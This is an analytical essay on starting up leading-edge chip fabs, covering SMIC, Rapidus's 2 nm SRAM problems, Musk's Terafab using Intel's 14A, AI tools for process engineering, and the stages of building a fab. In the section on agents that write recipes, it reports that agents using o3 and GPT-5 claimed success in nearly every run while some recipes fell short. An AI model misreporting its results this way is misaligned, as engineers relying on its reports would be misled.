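SMIC had started work on 14 nm before Liang joined. In 2015 it formed a joint project with Huawei, Qualcomm and imec, and reportedly aimed for production by 2020. Compared with that schedule, he saved it a year at most, unless the project was badly behind when he took over. SMIC also had an easier target than Samsung, because by 2019 toolmakers had been supporting FinFET customers for years.

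SMIC's next step was harder to explain without Liang. By 2022 it had made a 7 nm chip without EUV tools, which it could not buy. The analysis firm TechInsights found the chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine. Liang had written a resignation letter in December 2020, after SMIC brought in Chiang, his former superior at TSMC, as vice chairman, but he stayed in the end. In the letter he said that he and a team of more than 2,000 engineers had developed five generations in three years. He was arguing for his own importance, but the engineers matter as much as the five generations, because Liang could choose what to try and recognise a familiar fault but still needed the team to run the wafers.

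## Rapidus and Terafab, newcomers with licensed processes

Liang Mong-song joined companies that already had working fabs and experienced engineers. Rapidus, a Japanese startup, and Terafab, a chip project of Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla, had neither when they began. Both want to start at the leading edge with a licensed process, though neither has ever run a volume fab. Rapidus is using a 2 nm process from IBM, and Terafab has chosen Intel's 14A, the generation after 18A.

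Rapidus started almost four years earlier, so there is much more evidence about it, and the latest news is discouraging.

### IBM's process in Hokkaido

Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and NTT, founded Rapidus in 2022. The government has since put in more than ¥2.35 trillion, or about $15 billion (Faisal, 2026, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*). IBM had shown a 2 nm test chip in 2021, but it had handed its chip factories to GlobalFoundries in 2015 and needed another company to manufacture the design. IBM Research's *Leading the future of semiconductors in Japan* describes an agreement for Rapidus engineers to join IBM's researchers at the Albany NanoTech Complex in New York and help turn the design into production-ready chips.

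About 150 Rapidus engineers went to Albany in stages from 2023, but it is less clear how long each of them stayed. In March 2026 Daniel Chiang reported in *Rapidus scales back US 2nm R&D early, raising timeline and funding concerns* that the company had begun cutting back this work because it was short of money and time. The earliest arrivals could therefore have had up to three years there, longer than Intel's "seed" employees spent in Oregon. But Albany is a research site, so nobody there could show them how the process behaves when thousands of wafers a month go through it.

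UMC had also bought into an unfinished IBM process. Rapidus seems to have sent many more people than UMC did, but it had no fabs of its own for them to return to.

Rapidus broke ground at Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido, in September 2023, and its first EUV scanner arrived in December 2024. Engineers made the first exposure about three months after delivery, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Unveils 2nm Progress* (2025), and the pilot line started in April 2025. By July 2025, 22 months after construction began, the line had produced working transistors, whereas TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three years to produce its first engineering wafers. Rapidus's president, Atsuyoshi Koike, did not disclose how many working chips the line had made, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025).

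### From transistors to memory cells

In November 2026, people familiar with the project said Rapidus still could not make usable SRAM, the fast memory built into every processor. The company needed stable SRAM production by the summer to stay on schedule, so it was at least several months late, according to 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026). The same people said it was also struggling with dust and particles in its cleanroom.

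An SRAM cell usually has six transistors. Four of them form a loop that holds a single bit, and the other two connect the loop to the rest of the chip. The transistors have to be closely matched, or the cell can lose its bit when the chip reads it. Chipmakers also pack these cells more tightly than almost anything else on the chip, so SRAM is a severe test of lithography and etching.

A processor needs hundreds of millions of these cells, and nearly all of them must work. If engineers test 1,000 transistors and find no faults, they can be fairly confident only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 are bad. At that rate, an array of 100 million cells could have about 1.8 million bad ones. Designers include spare rows to replace faulty cells, but these cover only a small number of faults. Working transistors are therefore weak evidence that a process is ready.

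Samsung's experience shows how wide this gap can be. Like Rapidus, it uses gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds thin sheets of silicon on every side. SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries* pointed out that Samsung's early "high volume" production of them consisted of one small Bitcoin-mining chip with no SRAM.

Rapidus's insiders may have meant either that no individual cell could hold a bit or that complete arrays had too many bad cells, which would be much less serious. In *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, Shilov (2026) thought that combining the transistors into memory cells was proving considerably harder than making the transistors.

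The particle problem probably has little to do with IBM's recipe, because a team new to running a cleanroom can have too many particles with any process. If the SRAM fails for some other reason, engineers could use Intel's method and check whether the same fault appears in Albany. Rapidus has made that comparison harder by cutting back its work there.

Rapidus disputes the gloomy account but declined to discuss technical details. It said that a panel of outside experts, commissioned by a government agency, had reported progress in September. Its chairman, Tetsuro Higashi, said in October that the project was on schedule. In April, Jacobs had reported in *Japan's Rapidus ramps up 2nm chip plans* that devices from the pilot line were meeting their planned electrical characteristics. All of this could be true of the transistors even if the memory still fails. Even the insiders thought that Rapidus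 might eventually succeed, after a delay of several years.

### Processing wafers singly

Rapidus hopes to make up for its inexperience by learning faster. Most fabs process wafers in large batches at some steps, especially in furnaces and chemical baths. Rapidus plans to process every wafer individually in the front end, where the transistors are made. It said at a 2025 conference that this would cut cycle time from a typical 120 days to 50, or 15 for urgent lots (van Gerven, 2025, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*).

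Processing wafers one at a time saves time on experiments. Suppose a batch furnace takes five hours to treat 100 wafers, while a single-wafer tool takes six minutes for each. The single-wafer tool finishes one experimental wafer in six minutes instead of five hours. Engineers can also use it to try ten temperatures in an hour, whereas the furnace needs a separate five-hour run for each temperature. But the single-wafer tool takes ten hours to treat 100 wafers, twice as long as the furnace.

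The method is therefore most useful on a lightly loaded pilot line. In a busy fab, slower tools create queues unless the company buys more of them. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* warned that single-wafer processing could raise production costs and might even lengthen cycle times, which Rapidus intends to shorten.

If Rapidus does reach its targets, its engineers could learn much faster. The table uses the six learning cycles that TSMC's Shang-Yi Chiang thought a new generation needed, and assumes that engineers spend 20 days after each run measuring the wafers and deciding what to change:

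| Cycle time | Six runs alone | Six runs with 20 days of analysis after each |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 720 days | 840 days |
| 50 days | 300 days | 420 days |
| 15 days | 90 days | 210 days |

Cutting the cycle time from 120 days to 15 moves wafers eight times as fast but speeds up learning only fourfold, because the analysis takes as long as before. Experiments also still need as many wafers.

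Rapidus also wants to use measurements from each wafer to adjust the process as it runs. AEI's *Rapidus Achieves New Milestone With 2nm Prototype* describes the result as a fab that learns and optimises in real time. Intel would have been wary of such adjustments, because they can hide an error in an input.

No published result yet shows that the plan works. About 16 months passed between Rapidus's first transistors and the November reports, long enough for nine full runs at 50 days each or four at 120 days. SRAM tests need only the lower layers of the chip, so those runs could have been shorter. Either the wafers are moving more slowly than planned, or the engineers are not learning enough from each run to fix the SRAM. To show that the method helps, Rapidus would have to keep cycle times short with the fab close to full. A measured cycle time of 50 days wouldn't be enough on its own, since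 wafers move quickly through any nearly empty fab.

### A phased start and few orders

On 3 December 2026 Faisal, citing the newspaper Nikkei, reported that Rapidus no longer planned to start making its standard and high-performance chips at the same time. It still plans to begin making standard 2 nm chips, for products such as cars and robots, between October 2027 and March 2028. Its high-performance chips for AI data centres will follow in the fiscal year starting April 2028, or later.

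An executive blamed customers' growing demands, which had slowed work on a process design kit, the models and rules designers need to lay out a chip. Rapidus now expects to deliver the standard kit around the start of 2027 and the high-performance kit around 2028. The SRAM trouble may also have contributed, since AI chips use a lot of SRAM. But standard processors need it too, so the first target is still at risk.

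The new schedule also leaves customers little time. A company that got the standard kit in January 2027 and wanted chips by March 2028 would have 14 months, and a 120-day cycle time would take up four of them. The first customers will probably have to start with preliminary kits and redo some of their work.

Rapidus has published no yield figures, and Faisal says only that yields were reportedly improving slowly. According to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026), the company had no firm volume order by July 2026, although it was talking to about 60 potential customers. Koike had named IBM and the chip designer Tenstorrent as the leading prospects in 2025. Because customers cannot easily judge a foundry that has never shipped anything, Rapidus is preparing software that predicts how a customer's existing design would perform on the 2 nm process. The consultancy Futurum, in *Rapidus’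 IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*, thinks this would make it cheaper for customers to consider a newcomer. But the accuracy of the predictions is limited by the measurements they are based on, and a fab can take few measurements until it has working SRAM.

In AiSeek's *Rapidus risks missing its March 2028 mass-production target after SRAM setback* (2026), Kazuyoshi Saito of IwaiCosmo Securities emphasised the difficulty of running a fab continuously at steady yields, while Nori Chiou of the investment firm White Oak Capital thought the main problem was finding enough orders to fill it. Each problem makes the other worse, because customers want to see yields before ordering, and a fab with few orders runs fewer wafers that it can use to improve its yields.

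### Terafab's first year

Terafab has no shortage of demand because its owners want the chips themselves. Musk announced the project in March 2026, and *Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas* (Carlson and Grush, 2026) reported the plan on 22 March. Intel joined on 7 April. According to The Next Web's *Intel joins Musk’s Terafab as foundry partner in $25B chip megaproject* (2026), the project aims to make enough chips each year to use a terawatt of power.

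That aim is far beyond any existing fab. A terawatt would power a billion chips drawing a kilowatt each. If these were the largest chips a scanner can print in one exposure and every one worked, making them in a year would take about a million wafers a month, roughly 50 times the capacity TSMC first announced for Arizona. Even if Terafab starts volume production on time, reaching a terawatt could take decades at the usual pace of fab building.

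Later in April Musk told Tesla's investors that Terafab would use Intel's 14A process, which was "in fact not yet totally complete". He expected it to be fairly mature by the time the project scaled up. Tesla would build a research fab in Texas for about $3 billion, able to process a few thousand wafers a month, and SpaceX would build the first large factory. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says his TeraFab facilities will use Intel's 14A process technology* predicted that splitting the work between the two companies would cause delays, because both boards would have to approve joint decisions and check them for conflicts of interest.

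On 30 June, *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager* (Zafar, 2026) reported that Terafab had hired Gary Jiang, who had spent 18 years at Intel running fabs in Arizona. Those fabs have repeatedly received processes from Oregon, so Jiang has probably seen transfers from the receiving end, where Terafab will be. In August, *Inside Terafab* (Yu, 2026) put the initial investment at $16.8 billion. Larger figures have also circulated, including $55 billion in Zafar's headline.

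In early October, rumours spread that TSMC would take over the project. *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab* (Shilov, 2026) reported on 7 October that Musk had denied the rumours but suggested subleasing cleanroom space. A day later, HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026) reported that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, had confirmed the 14A licence and said that Musk's team would build and run the factory. TSMC would not license its process, but it might help to build and maintain the plant in return for leasing part of it. The two companies may not reach an agreement, because TSMC's chief executive insists on running any plant it uses.

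On 20 October Musk gave the third quarter of 2028 as the target for volume production. He called the schedule "very aggressive" and put "big error bars" on it, according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). InternetUA's *Маск планує запустити серійне виробництво чипів Terafab у 2028 році* (2026) reports that he also mentioned the fourth quarter, and that Terafab aims to have a working SRAM test chip from its Austin research site around May or June 2027. This appears to be the latest schedule.

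### Is 2028 plausible?

The third quarter of 2028 is about two and a half years after the March announcement. TSMC took about four and a half years in Arizona and about three in Kumamoto, where it was installing much simpler processes. Intel's Fab 52 took about a year from tool installation to saleable chips. If Terafab matched that, it would have to start installing tools by about September 2027. If it took two years, like TSMC's first Arizona fab, installation should already have begun.

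Musk's case rests partly on money and a guaranteed customer. Tesla and SpaceX can commit to buying the output before anybody knows the yield, which no customer has done for Rapidus. They can also tolerate expensive early chips if they cannot get enough elsewhere. Tom's Hardware thinks developing a process from scratch could take a decade, and the licence saves much of that time. Musk thanked ASML and other toolmakers for speeding up deliveries, but did not directly answer when an analyst asked whether SpaceX had ordered any EUV scanners.

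Intel may also be a better licensor than IBM was for UMC. It plans to use 14A in its own fabs and sell it to other customers, so it has strong reasons to find and fix its faults, as Samsung did when it licensed 14 nm to GlobalFoundries. Intel aims to cut 14A's defect density by more than half between mid-2026 and early 2027.

But that would be a result at Intel, and somebody would still have to reproduce it in Texas. Tom's Hardware doubted that Terafab could transfer the recipes, tune the tools and raise yields on a process far more complex than those of a decade ago, noting that even GlobalFoundries had needed about two years with Samsung's process. In *Terafab Partnership*, the newsletter techsoda saw Intel's arrival as a sign that Musk had found chipmaking harder than expected, and quoted the analyst Andrew Lu, who thought Terafab would probably still have to license memory technology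 from South Korea.

The shortage of trained people looks like the most serious weakness. Jiang is only one manager, whereas Intel sent about 400 people to Oregon for more than a year before restarting a single fab with a new process. Terafab could hire more veterans, but many of the people who know 14A best are at Intel, which needs them for its own factories. To have a comparable group ready to run wafers in early 2028, Terafab would need several hundred people working at Intel's development fab by about the beginning of 2027.

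Tesla's research fab may not fill this gap. Musk said he wanted to use it to test "new physics" and other ideas for making chips, and Tom's Hardware expected it to have little to do with 14A. In that case the research staff would gain general experience running a fab, but SpaceX would have to receive the process directly from Intel.

SemiAnalysis has argued, with Rapidus in mind, that newcomers in general have a better chance now because every leading chipmaker is changing to gate-all-around transistors and moving the power wiring to the back of the chip. These changes make some of the incumbents' experience less valuable. The history of DRAM partly supports this, since experience with one generation often did not clearly help with the next. But most of a new process is still familiar work such as cleaning, etching and keeping particles out. Rapidus's reported trouble in its cleanroom suggests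 that a newcomer can fall behind on those steps even when its new transistors work.

### What to watch for

These cases make different predictions about the next two years:

| Date | Milestone | What a miss would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Rapidus demonstrates a large working SRAM array and releases its standard design kit | The process or the fab still has a basic fault |
| Early 2027 | Intel gets 14A to 0.1–0.2 defects per square centimetre | Terafab will be copying an unfinished process |
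| Early 2027 | Several hundred Terafab employees are training at Intel | The volume fab will open with too few experienced people |
| May–June 2027 | Terafab's SRAM test chip works | Its research team is learning more slowly than planned |
| About September 2027 | Tools, including EUV scanners, are going into SpaceX's fab | Volume production in 2028 is very unlikely |
| October 2027–March 2028 | Rapidus ships standard chips to paying customers | Its delay is longer than it has admitted |
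| July–December 2028 | Terafab makes chips in volume | Musk's schedule was too short |

An announcement of "working SRAM" means much more if the company gives the size of the array, the share of arrays that work and how densely it packed the cells, because large, widely spaced cells are easier to make. Terafab's test chip will be weak evidence about the licensed process unless it uses 14A. A company can declare "volume production" at a few hundred wafers a month. For both newcomers, the most convincing evidence would be the yield for a chip of known size, preferably reported by a customer who could have bought the chip elsewhere.

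## AI systems as process engineers

Rapidus and Terafab both need more experienced process engineers than they have, so it matters how much of the work AI can do. In the best-known test, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition tools, had three algorithms compete with human engineers to develop an etching recipe (*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, 2023).

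### The etching game

The task was to etch a deep, narrow hole through a film of silicon dioxide in a simulator. For each recipe, players chose 11 settings, including pressure, plasma power, gas flows and wafer temperature. The simulator returned six measurements and a cross-sectional picture of the hole, and a player won when all six measurements were within tolerance. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000 for the wafer and its measurements, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000 for running the tool. A player's score, called cost-to-target, was the total they had spent when they won.

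The best of three senior engineers won, spending $105,000. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones to make the same progress. All the engineers improved quickly at first, then struggled to get all six measurements right at once.

The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far, then chooses the next recipe by weighing its predicted performance against the uncertainty of that prediction. Each algorithm made 100 attempts, and only 13 of the 300 beat the best engineer. Kanarik and colleagues let one losing attempt continue, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

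The algorithms lost because they began with no knowledge of etching. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of success. Each attempt started with 32 random recipes, which would cost at least $33,000. The algorithm could then test at most 36 more before it had cost as much as the engineer, which is very few for learning how 11 settings interact. The engineers already knew roughly what more oxygen or more power would do, and they could look at the cross-sections, which the algorithms did not use.

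The best approach was for the top engineer to make the early attempts and narrow the range of each setting, then hand over to an algorithm. With the best algorithm and the best moment for the handover, the median cost fell to $52,000. An earlier handover left the algorithm with too little guidance, and a later one wasted money on the engineer's fine-tuning. A random recipe from the narrowed ranges was about 90 times as likely to succeed as one from the full ranges, so much of the engineer's value lay in ruling out unpromising settings.

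The simulator left out most of what makes a real fab difficult, including chamber drift, variation in incoming wafers and measurement error. Kanarik and colleagues adjusted it until it reproduced experimental results qualitatively, and the abstract of a later talk, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, says the simulator "is not precisely predictive". The game also covered a single step, so a recipe could not cause problems in later steps. A simulator includes only the variables its makers know about, and this one had no equivalent of Intel's coolant hose, so the game could not show whether anyone would have found such a fault.

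### Agents that write recipes

Language models may be able to take over the engineer's part of this combination, because they start with broad general knowledge. Work outside chipmaking supports this. *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design* (2026) searched for good mixtures of ingredients, and a language model alone did best in 14 of 24 categories after five trials. After ten, it only tied with a method in which the model chose what to vary and Bayesian optimisation chose how much. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) likewise describes research in which a language model's hypotheses helped most during early exploration.

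*VPEvolve* (Li, Dong et al., 2026) tested an AI agent, a language model that can use software tools, on editing the recipes for distorting lithography masks. The test used 20 small layouts in a commercial simulator, with ten trials per layout. On average, the agent reduced the largest error in the position of a printed edge from 20.2 nm to 10.5 nm, while Bayesian optimisation reduced it only to 19.8 nm. The optimiser could only tune settings chosen in advance, but the agent could also write a new rule for a pattern that printed badly. Other agents that could write such rules got no lower than 17.1 nm, so much of the gain probably came from this agent's layout analysis and running notes on past trials. The study did not include human engineers.

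The most informative test on a real machine involved X-ray mirrors rather than chips. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude wrote recipes for a sputtering system, which deposits thin films by knocking atoms off a solid target. Each mirror had 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, and each pair was supposed to be 6.85 nm thick. Claude based the first two mirrors on the laboratory's recorded deposition rates, and their pairs were about 20% too thick, mainly because carbon was building up 30% faster than recorded. It then calculated new rates from the measurements, and the next two mirrors were off by 2.3% and 0.8%. The AI sessions cost about $42.

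The team planned to make a mirror from a human-written recipe as a baseline but never did. Penkov also owns the company that sells the control software. Even so, the experiment shows what an agent misses when it relies on records. The best earlier sample had no saved recipe, and one file was attached to the wrong sample. People had to add process knowledge the records lacked, such as how to set up the vacuum and gas. In one run the operator forgot to load anything to coat, and the machine carried out every step on an empty holder because the agent could not detect the mistake.

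An agent's report of success is also weak evidence. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, asked agents to tune a simulated process that builds a film by exposing a surface to two gases in turn. Each exposure has to last long enough to saturate the surface. The agents, which used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 (since overtaken by newer models), reported success in nearly every run. But when GPT-5 began a slow process with exposures that were much too short, its final recipes grew on average only 86% of the full thickness per cycle.

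*Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of model on the etching targets from Lam's game. The model needed five trials, compared with at least 20 for Lam's combined method and 84 for a senior engineer. This comparison is weak because the other two numbers come from the 2023 study, which used a different simulation. The new model had also been trained on an imitation of the machine before its trials were counted.

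### Results from real wafers

Results from real wafers are more modest. In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025) tuned a laser that cuts finished wafers into chips. An expert who started from a standard recipe reached 3.01 wafers an hour. Bayesian optimisation reached 3.25, an 8% gain, with chips of similar strength. The expert then refined the algorithm's recipe and reached 4.03, 34% faster than the expert alone. This time the algorithm went before the expert, though it had some standard recipes to start from.

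The algorithm did not save time or material. It took about three weeks and four wafers, while an engineer typically needs two to four weeks and two or three wafers. Dicing is also unusually easy to experiment on, since one wafer has room for dozens of trials and nobody has to wait for later steps to see the result.

A system from AMEC, a Chinese maker of etching tools, adjusts recipes between production runs to correct for drifting chambers and variation in the incoming wafers. According to 上海经信委's *AI驱动Run-to-Run智能工艺优化，赋能先进半导体装备提质增效* (2026), a Shanghai government guide to industrial AI, dozens of production lines use it. The guide reports that, compared with manual tuning, etching became more than 50% more uniform on average, and the number of wafers reworked because of poor control fell by 30 to 50%. These are the company's own figures, and a percentage gain in uniformity is hard to judge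 without the starting values.

Intel uses AI agents on its fabs' critical facility equipment. 이 (2026), in *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감*, reports that they found anomalies 30% faster and saved about $7.5 million a year in one case. This is useful in a running fab, but it does not involve writing process recipes.

### Predicting measurements from sensors

Fabs measure only some of their wafers, but their tools record sensor readings while processing every one. Virtual metrology uses those readings to predict what a measurement would have shown. *Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?* (Li, Hsieh and Cheng, 2026) tested TabPFN-3.5, a general-purpose model for tabular data, on 3,622 production samples from six process conditions. Engineers gave the model examples of sensor readings paired with measurements, and it predicted measurements for other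 wafers without being trained for each condition.

It had the lowest average error of nine models in all six conditions. The table gives the error as a percentage of the standard deviation of the measurements. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, somebody who always guessed the average would have an error of about 80%.

| Process | TabPFN-3.5 | Best of the other eight models |
|---|---|---|
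| Diffusion A | 37% | 52% |
| Diffusion B | 35% | 43% |
| Diffusion C | 54% | 61% |
| Diffusion D | 69% | 74% |
| Etching | 64% | 64% |
| Thin film | 68% | 70% |

The model was therefore quite informative for two of the diffusion processes, but only somewhat better than guessing the average for etching and thin films. The test also mixed early and late lots, so it does not show how accurate the predictions remain as a tool drifts. On another etching line, introducing a new product with the same recipe had raised an older model's error from 10 to 44.

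Another problem is that a new fab has few measured wafers to use as examples. In a separate test on Diffusion A, the error was 29% of the standard deviation with 393 examples but typically 69% with 30.

### How sensor data could replace unwritten knowledge

Much of what a recipe leaves out still shows up in sensor data. With Intel's coolant hose, for example, a tool might record the temperature of the electrode that the hose cools. A model comparing two fabs could then detect that one electrode runs hotter and that its wafers come out differently, without any data on the hose itself. Engineers could use that result to start at the electrode, trace the pipework to the cause, and add the hose length to the specification.

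The virtual metrology results give some support to this. TabPFN-3.5 did better with second-by-second readings than with a summary of each recipe step, and on Diffusion A the summary raised its error by 81%. The detail lost in the summary may include brief events such as the rush of gas when a valve opens, which was one of Intel's reasons for copying pipes. Engineers would still have to confirm any suspected cause with an experiment.

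People can sometimes turn what an algorithm finds into instructions that others can use. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, Penkov and colleagues extracted rules from an automated system's experiments, and a person followed them by hand. After 58 runs, this person had nearly matched the system's best film. After further refinement, the person's film was better, scoring 163 on a measure of disorder against the system's 182.

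Similar methods could help with fault diagnosis. *SemiFA* (2026) describes an agent that compares a picture of a defect with tool alarms, sensor readings and the five most similar past cases, then ranks possible causes. For example, it might link a ring of defects to a drift in the plasma's power supply. Leachman's yield engineers made this kind of judgement from experience.

The most relevant use of AI in process transfer is chamber matching, which means getting supposedly identical chambers to behave alike. Engineers usually compare each chamber with a trusted reference, which is hard to find in a working fab. In *Tool-to-Tool Matching Analysis Based Difference Score Computation Methods for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Bharadwaja, Jandial and colleagues (2025) developed scores that identify mismatches without a reference, though they don't correct them. The scores can cover tools from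 different makers. The researchers' best score had a correlation above 0.95 with the variance of the data, which they expected to be higher for mismatched tools.

Kanarik and colleagues expected algorithms to be especially useful for moving a process to another tool, because the process would already be close to its target and need only fine-tuning, but they did not test this. Such fine-tuning also conflicts with Intel's rule against adjusting settings until the output matches. An automatic controller could compensate for a badly calibrated furnace within a few runs, hiding the error faster than an engineer would. The safer use of AI in a transfer is to compare the inputs first, as Intel's engineers did.

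### What the data leave out

Sensors record only what somebody thought to measure. If a fab has no instrument for an impurity in its gas, no model can detect that impurity directly, although it may detect the effects on the wafers. A technician's skill at rebuilding a vacuum chamber leaves even less of a record.

Useful examples of failure are also scarce. A fault that affects one lot in 10,000 occurs about five times a year in a fab that processes 4,000 lots a month. Engineers need the most help with a new process, but a system that searches past cases will find few close matches for it.

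The data that do exist are often hard to combine. *AI and the future of epitaxy* (Bastiman and Lorente, 2026) describes isolated tools, inconsistent units and knowledge that remains "embedded in the experience of the operator". Bastiman and Lorente sell software meant to solve this problem, but Penkov's archive had similar defects.

Secrecy also limits the data available to outsiders. According to *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026), researchers commonly withhold recipe values when they publish. The public text used to train language models therefore includes plenty of plasma chemistry but few complete production recipes. Chipmakers can give a model their own records, and the largest may already have better systems than any they have published.

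### Improving a step and starting up a fab

These results come from simulations, laboratory machines, single steps or equipment in running fabs, and none covers bringing up a whole process at a new site. In a running fab, most of the process already works, so engineers can change one step and compare the result with thousands of earlier wafers. In a new fab, many steps may be wrong at once, and there are few earlier wafers to compare against. An agent that halves the number of trials needed to tune an etch saves time on that step, but it may still take weeks to find out whether the etch has damaged the transistors.

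A receiving fab benefits if it can use the development fab's data, because a model could then compare the two sites tool by tool from the first wafer. This would work best with identical tools, though even those need some new measurements. According to Li, Hsieh and Cheng, one earlier method had to retrain its model on a few wafers from each new tool, even one of the same type. AI could therefore make copying more valuable, because a model can use the original tool's data when working with each copy. Terafab could benefit if Intel shares its sensor data along with the 14A recipes. Rapidus has no records from a volume fab to compare with its own measurements.

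## How fast a capable agent could build a leading-edge fab

A capable agent, whether a company, a government or an AI system, with plenty of money and excellent judgement would probably need three to five years to build a leading-edge fab if it copied a working process with the owner's help. Most of that time would go to permits, construction and tools. Developing a new process in the new fab would probably add about a year. Both estimates assume that toolmakers and experienced engineers are willing to help.

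### Permits and construction

Exyte, an engineering firm that designs and builds fabs, says a fab takes a total of about 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Permits take longer in the United States, and crews there don't work around the clock. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* cites a 2017 finding by presidential advisers that permits for larger American fabs can take 12 to 18 months.

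Reports differ on what Exyte's totals include. Tom's Hardware divides them into permits, design and construction, while TrendForce describes the American total as running to the start of production. The totals probably stop when the building is ready for tools, because TrendForce's description would require a Taiwanese builder to obtain permits, build the fab and equip it in 19 months.

An agent could save some of this time with better planning. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* recommends "virtual commissioning", in which engineers look for problems in a digital model before building the plant. But the agent would save far more time by choosing a country with quick permits and builders who have built fabs before. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* found that few American builders had the necessary experience, because the country had not built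 large fabs for more than 20 years.

### The queue for scanners

ASML is the only company that makes EUV scanners. It shipped 48 in 2025, according to Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments* (2026). In July, ASML (2026) said it had capacity for around 65 scanners of the standard type in 2026. It planned to add 30% for 2027, bringing capacity to about 85 a year, and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring it to about 110. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* reports that customers had already booked nearly all of the new capacity for 2027.

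In October ASML warned that even this planned supply would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026). Nordqvist (2026) reported in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that some customers were already interested in ordering for 2029 and 2030.

A single fab needs a noticeable share of this output. Suppose each wafer needs 27 EUV exposures, in line with the number reported for Samsung's 2 nm process, and a scanner averages 100 exposures an hour after allowing for maintenance. A fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month then needs about eight scanners, or 9% of ASML's planned output for 2027. A project on the scale of Terafab's terawatt goal, at a million wafers a month, would need about 370 scanners, more than ASML expects to make in 2026, 2027 and 2028 combined.

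Newcomers also have to compete with very large customers for EUV machines. *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (LaPedus, 2026) quotes an estimate by TD Cowen analyst Krish Sankar that TSMC could get 38 of 88 machines in 2027, although it wants about 45. That shortfall of about seven machines is roughly one new fab's entire requirement.

The normal wait is 12 to 18 months, according to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer who develops AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States. An agent that ordered in December 2026 would probably wait until at least 2028, unless it persuaded another customer to give up its place in the queue.

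Offering more money would do little to shorten the queue. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, a post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, Nvidia's 2025 earnings alone could pay for three years of TSMC's capital spending. If Nvidia spent that money on scanners, ASML would still need more lenses, trained assemblers and factory space before it could deliver them.

The agent could also try ASML's newer high-NA scanners, which print finer features. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel has qualified some layers of its 18A process on both these machines and the standard ones, with matching yields. But Intel did this at its development site in Oregon, on a process it already knew. A newcomer that switched during a transfer would lose part of the benefit of copying.

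### Adding up the stages

The Samsung engineer puts the assembly and set-up of an EUV scanner at seven to nine months in all. Rapidus made its first exposure about three months after delivery, but one exposure is a long way from a qualified fab with hundreds of working tools. The stages below are the main parts of the schedule:

| Stage | Likely time | Work that can go on at the same time |
|---|---|---|
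| Permits, design and construction | 19 months in Taiwan, 38 in the US | Ordering tools, training staff, developing the process elsewhere |
| EUV scanners, from order to delivery | 12–18 months, or longer while ASML is sold out | Permits and construction |
| Installing and qualifying tools, up to the first saleable chips | About 12 months at Intel's Fab 52, 24 at TSMC's first Arizona fab | The end of construction |
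| Yield ramp for a copied process | About 6 months | Early sales and installation of later tools |
| Yield ramp for a new leading-edge process | 12–24 months | Early sales, if some chips work |

A copied fab takes 19 + 12 + 6 = 37 months with the shorter times and 38 + 24 + 6 = 68 months with the longer ones. The longer total is too pessimistic because crews can install the first tools while others finish the building. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production.

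Waiting for scanners adds no time to these totals if they arrive by the time the building is ready. In Taiwan that allows 19 months for delivery, which is enough for the normal wait but not for a queue that runs into 2029. If the supplier is sold out, an agent could finish the building quickly and still have to wait for scanners to install.

A new process need not add much time if the agent has a development line elsewhere, because engineers can work on the process during construction. Rapidus tried to do this by sending engineers to IBM's site in Albany. An agent with nowhere to run wafers has to do most of this work after its own tools arrive.

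### Six passes through the fab

At 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer, a process with 80 layers takes 80 to 120 days for one full pass. If the engineers need six passes, the number TSMC's Shang-Yi Chiang suggested for a new generation, and each depends on the results of the one before, the work takes 480 to 720 days, or about 16 to 24 months.

There are three obvious ways to shorten this. Better reasoning might halve the number of passes. Priority wafers, which go to the front of every queue, might move twice as fast. Or engineers might replace four of the six passes with tests that cover only 20 layers. With these particular numbers, each change happens to save the same amount of time:

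| Approach | Time in the fab |
|---|---|
| Six full passes | 480–720 days |
| Three full passes | 240–360 days |
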